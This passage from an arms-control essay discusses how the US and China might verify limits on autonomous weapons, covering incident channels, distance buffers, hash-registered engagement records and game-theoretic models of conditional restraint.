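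Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a more specific understanding from September, which includes a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. A ten-minute call is too slow to stop a ten-second exchange, but it may keep officers from treating a machine's mistake as the start of a war.

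Xi also agreed with President Joe Biden in 2024 that people must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to The Standard. Such an agreement is easier to reach because the harm from a mistaken nuclear launch would far outweigh anything either side could expect to gain from a faster decision.

### Verifying a delay

Even a precise agreement on waiting times would be difficult to check. A five-second wait may be a single number in a program, and an operator could change it to zero after the inspectors left without changing how the launcher looks. Governments are also unlikely to let a rival read the code that runs their air defences, since it would reveal how to defeat them.

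Captured weapons provide some evidence. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that the code in the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted. But Russia could encrypt the code in later drones, and one drone's code doesn't show what the others are running.

Observers can learn more from hardware and behaviour:

| What to observe | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
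|---|---|---|
| Antennas, cables and radio signals | A drone with no link can't receive approval in flight | That anyone uses a link that exists |
| Time between a test target's appearance and the launch | A response faster than the agreed minimum breaks the limit | That a slow response involved any thought |
| Where each side keeps its automated weapons | Whether they are outside an agreed zone | What they will do if they enter it |
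| Records of each engagement | Whether someone later changed them | That the original entry was true |

In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way to keep such records secret. Each side would store the evidence of human control over an engagement in a file and register the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. After a suspicious incident, inspectors could ask for the file and compare it with the registered code.

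Distance may be the easiest kind of delay to verify. If two sides keep their armed drones 30 km apart, a drone flying at 50 metres per second needs ten minutes to cross the gap, whatever its software does. The other side can use that time to identify it and decide how to respond. Horowitz and Scharre suggested similar measures in *AI and International Stability* (2021), including areas closed to autonomous weapons and an agreement on how such weapons should behave near one another. Their model was the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for their warships' conduct at sea.

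### Restraint with conditions

A force can also make its limit on automation conditional on its opponent keeping a similar one. This works best when being slower than the opponent would hurt the force much more than being faster would help it. Suppose being faster gains 2, being slower loses 10, and the mistakes caused by automating lose 5. If the opponent waits, automating gives −3 and waiting gives 0. If the opponent automates, automating gives −5 and waiting gives −10. Each side does better by matching the other, so restraint can last if each can see that the other is keeping its limit.

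The threat of a lapse can also work when speed decides each encounter, if the encounters repeat. In the first version of the game, a force that breaks the limit gains 7 in each encounter until the other side responds, and loses 3 in each one after that. If the other side responds after one encounter, keeping the limit is the better choice as long as each encounter has more than a 70% chance of leading to another. If the response takes four encounters, that chance must be above about 91%. A government that expects to win the war in its first battle therefore has little reason to keep such a limit.

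Responding too quickly to an apparent breach is also risky, because an observer may misjudge when an opponent's clock started. If an honest opponent appears to break the limit in 5% of encounters, a rule that lapses at the first apparent breach has about a 64% chance of lapsing within 20 encounters. Requiring three apparent breaches cuts that chance to about 8%. The two sides could use the incident channel to discuss the first two breaches.

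The restrained force can build and test an automatic mode but keep it locked. Aegis and Patriot crews can already choose between approving each engagement and letting the system fire. With an automatic mode ready, the force might lose one exchange before switching to it, instead of a whole war. But the opponent also knows the mode exists, and may fear that the force will unlock it without warning.

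The requirement to deliberate should lapse only for the mission in which the opponent's speed matters. If an enemy automates its drone duels, a force may need to automate its own, but it has no new reason to stop checking buildings for families. The legal duty to take feasible precautions still applies, because civilians keep their protection even when their own side breaks the law.
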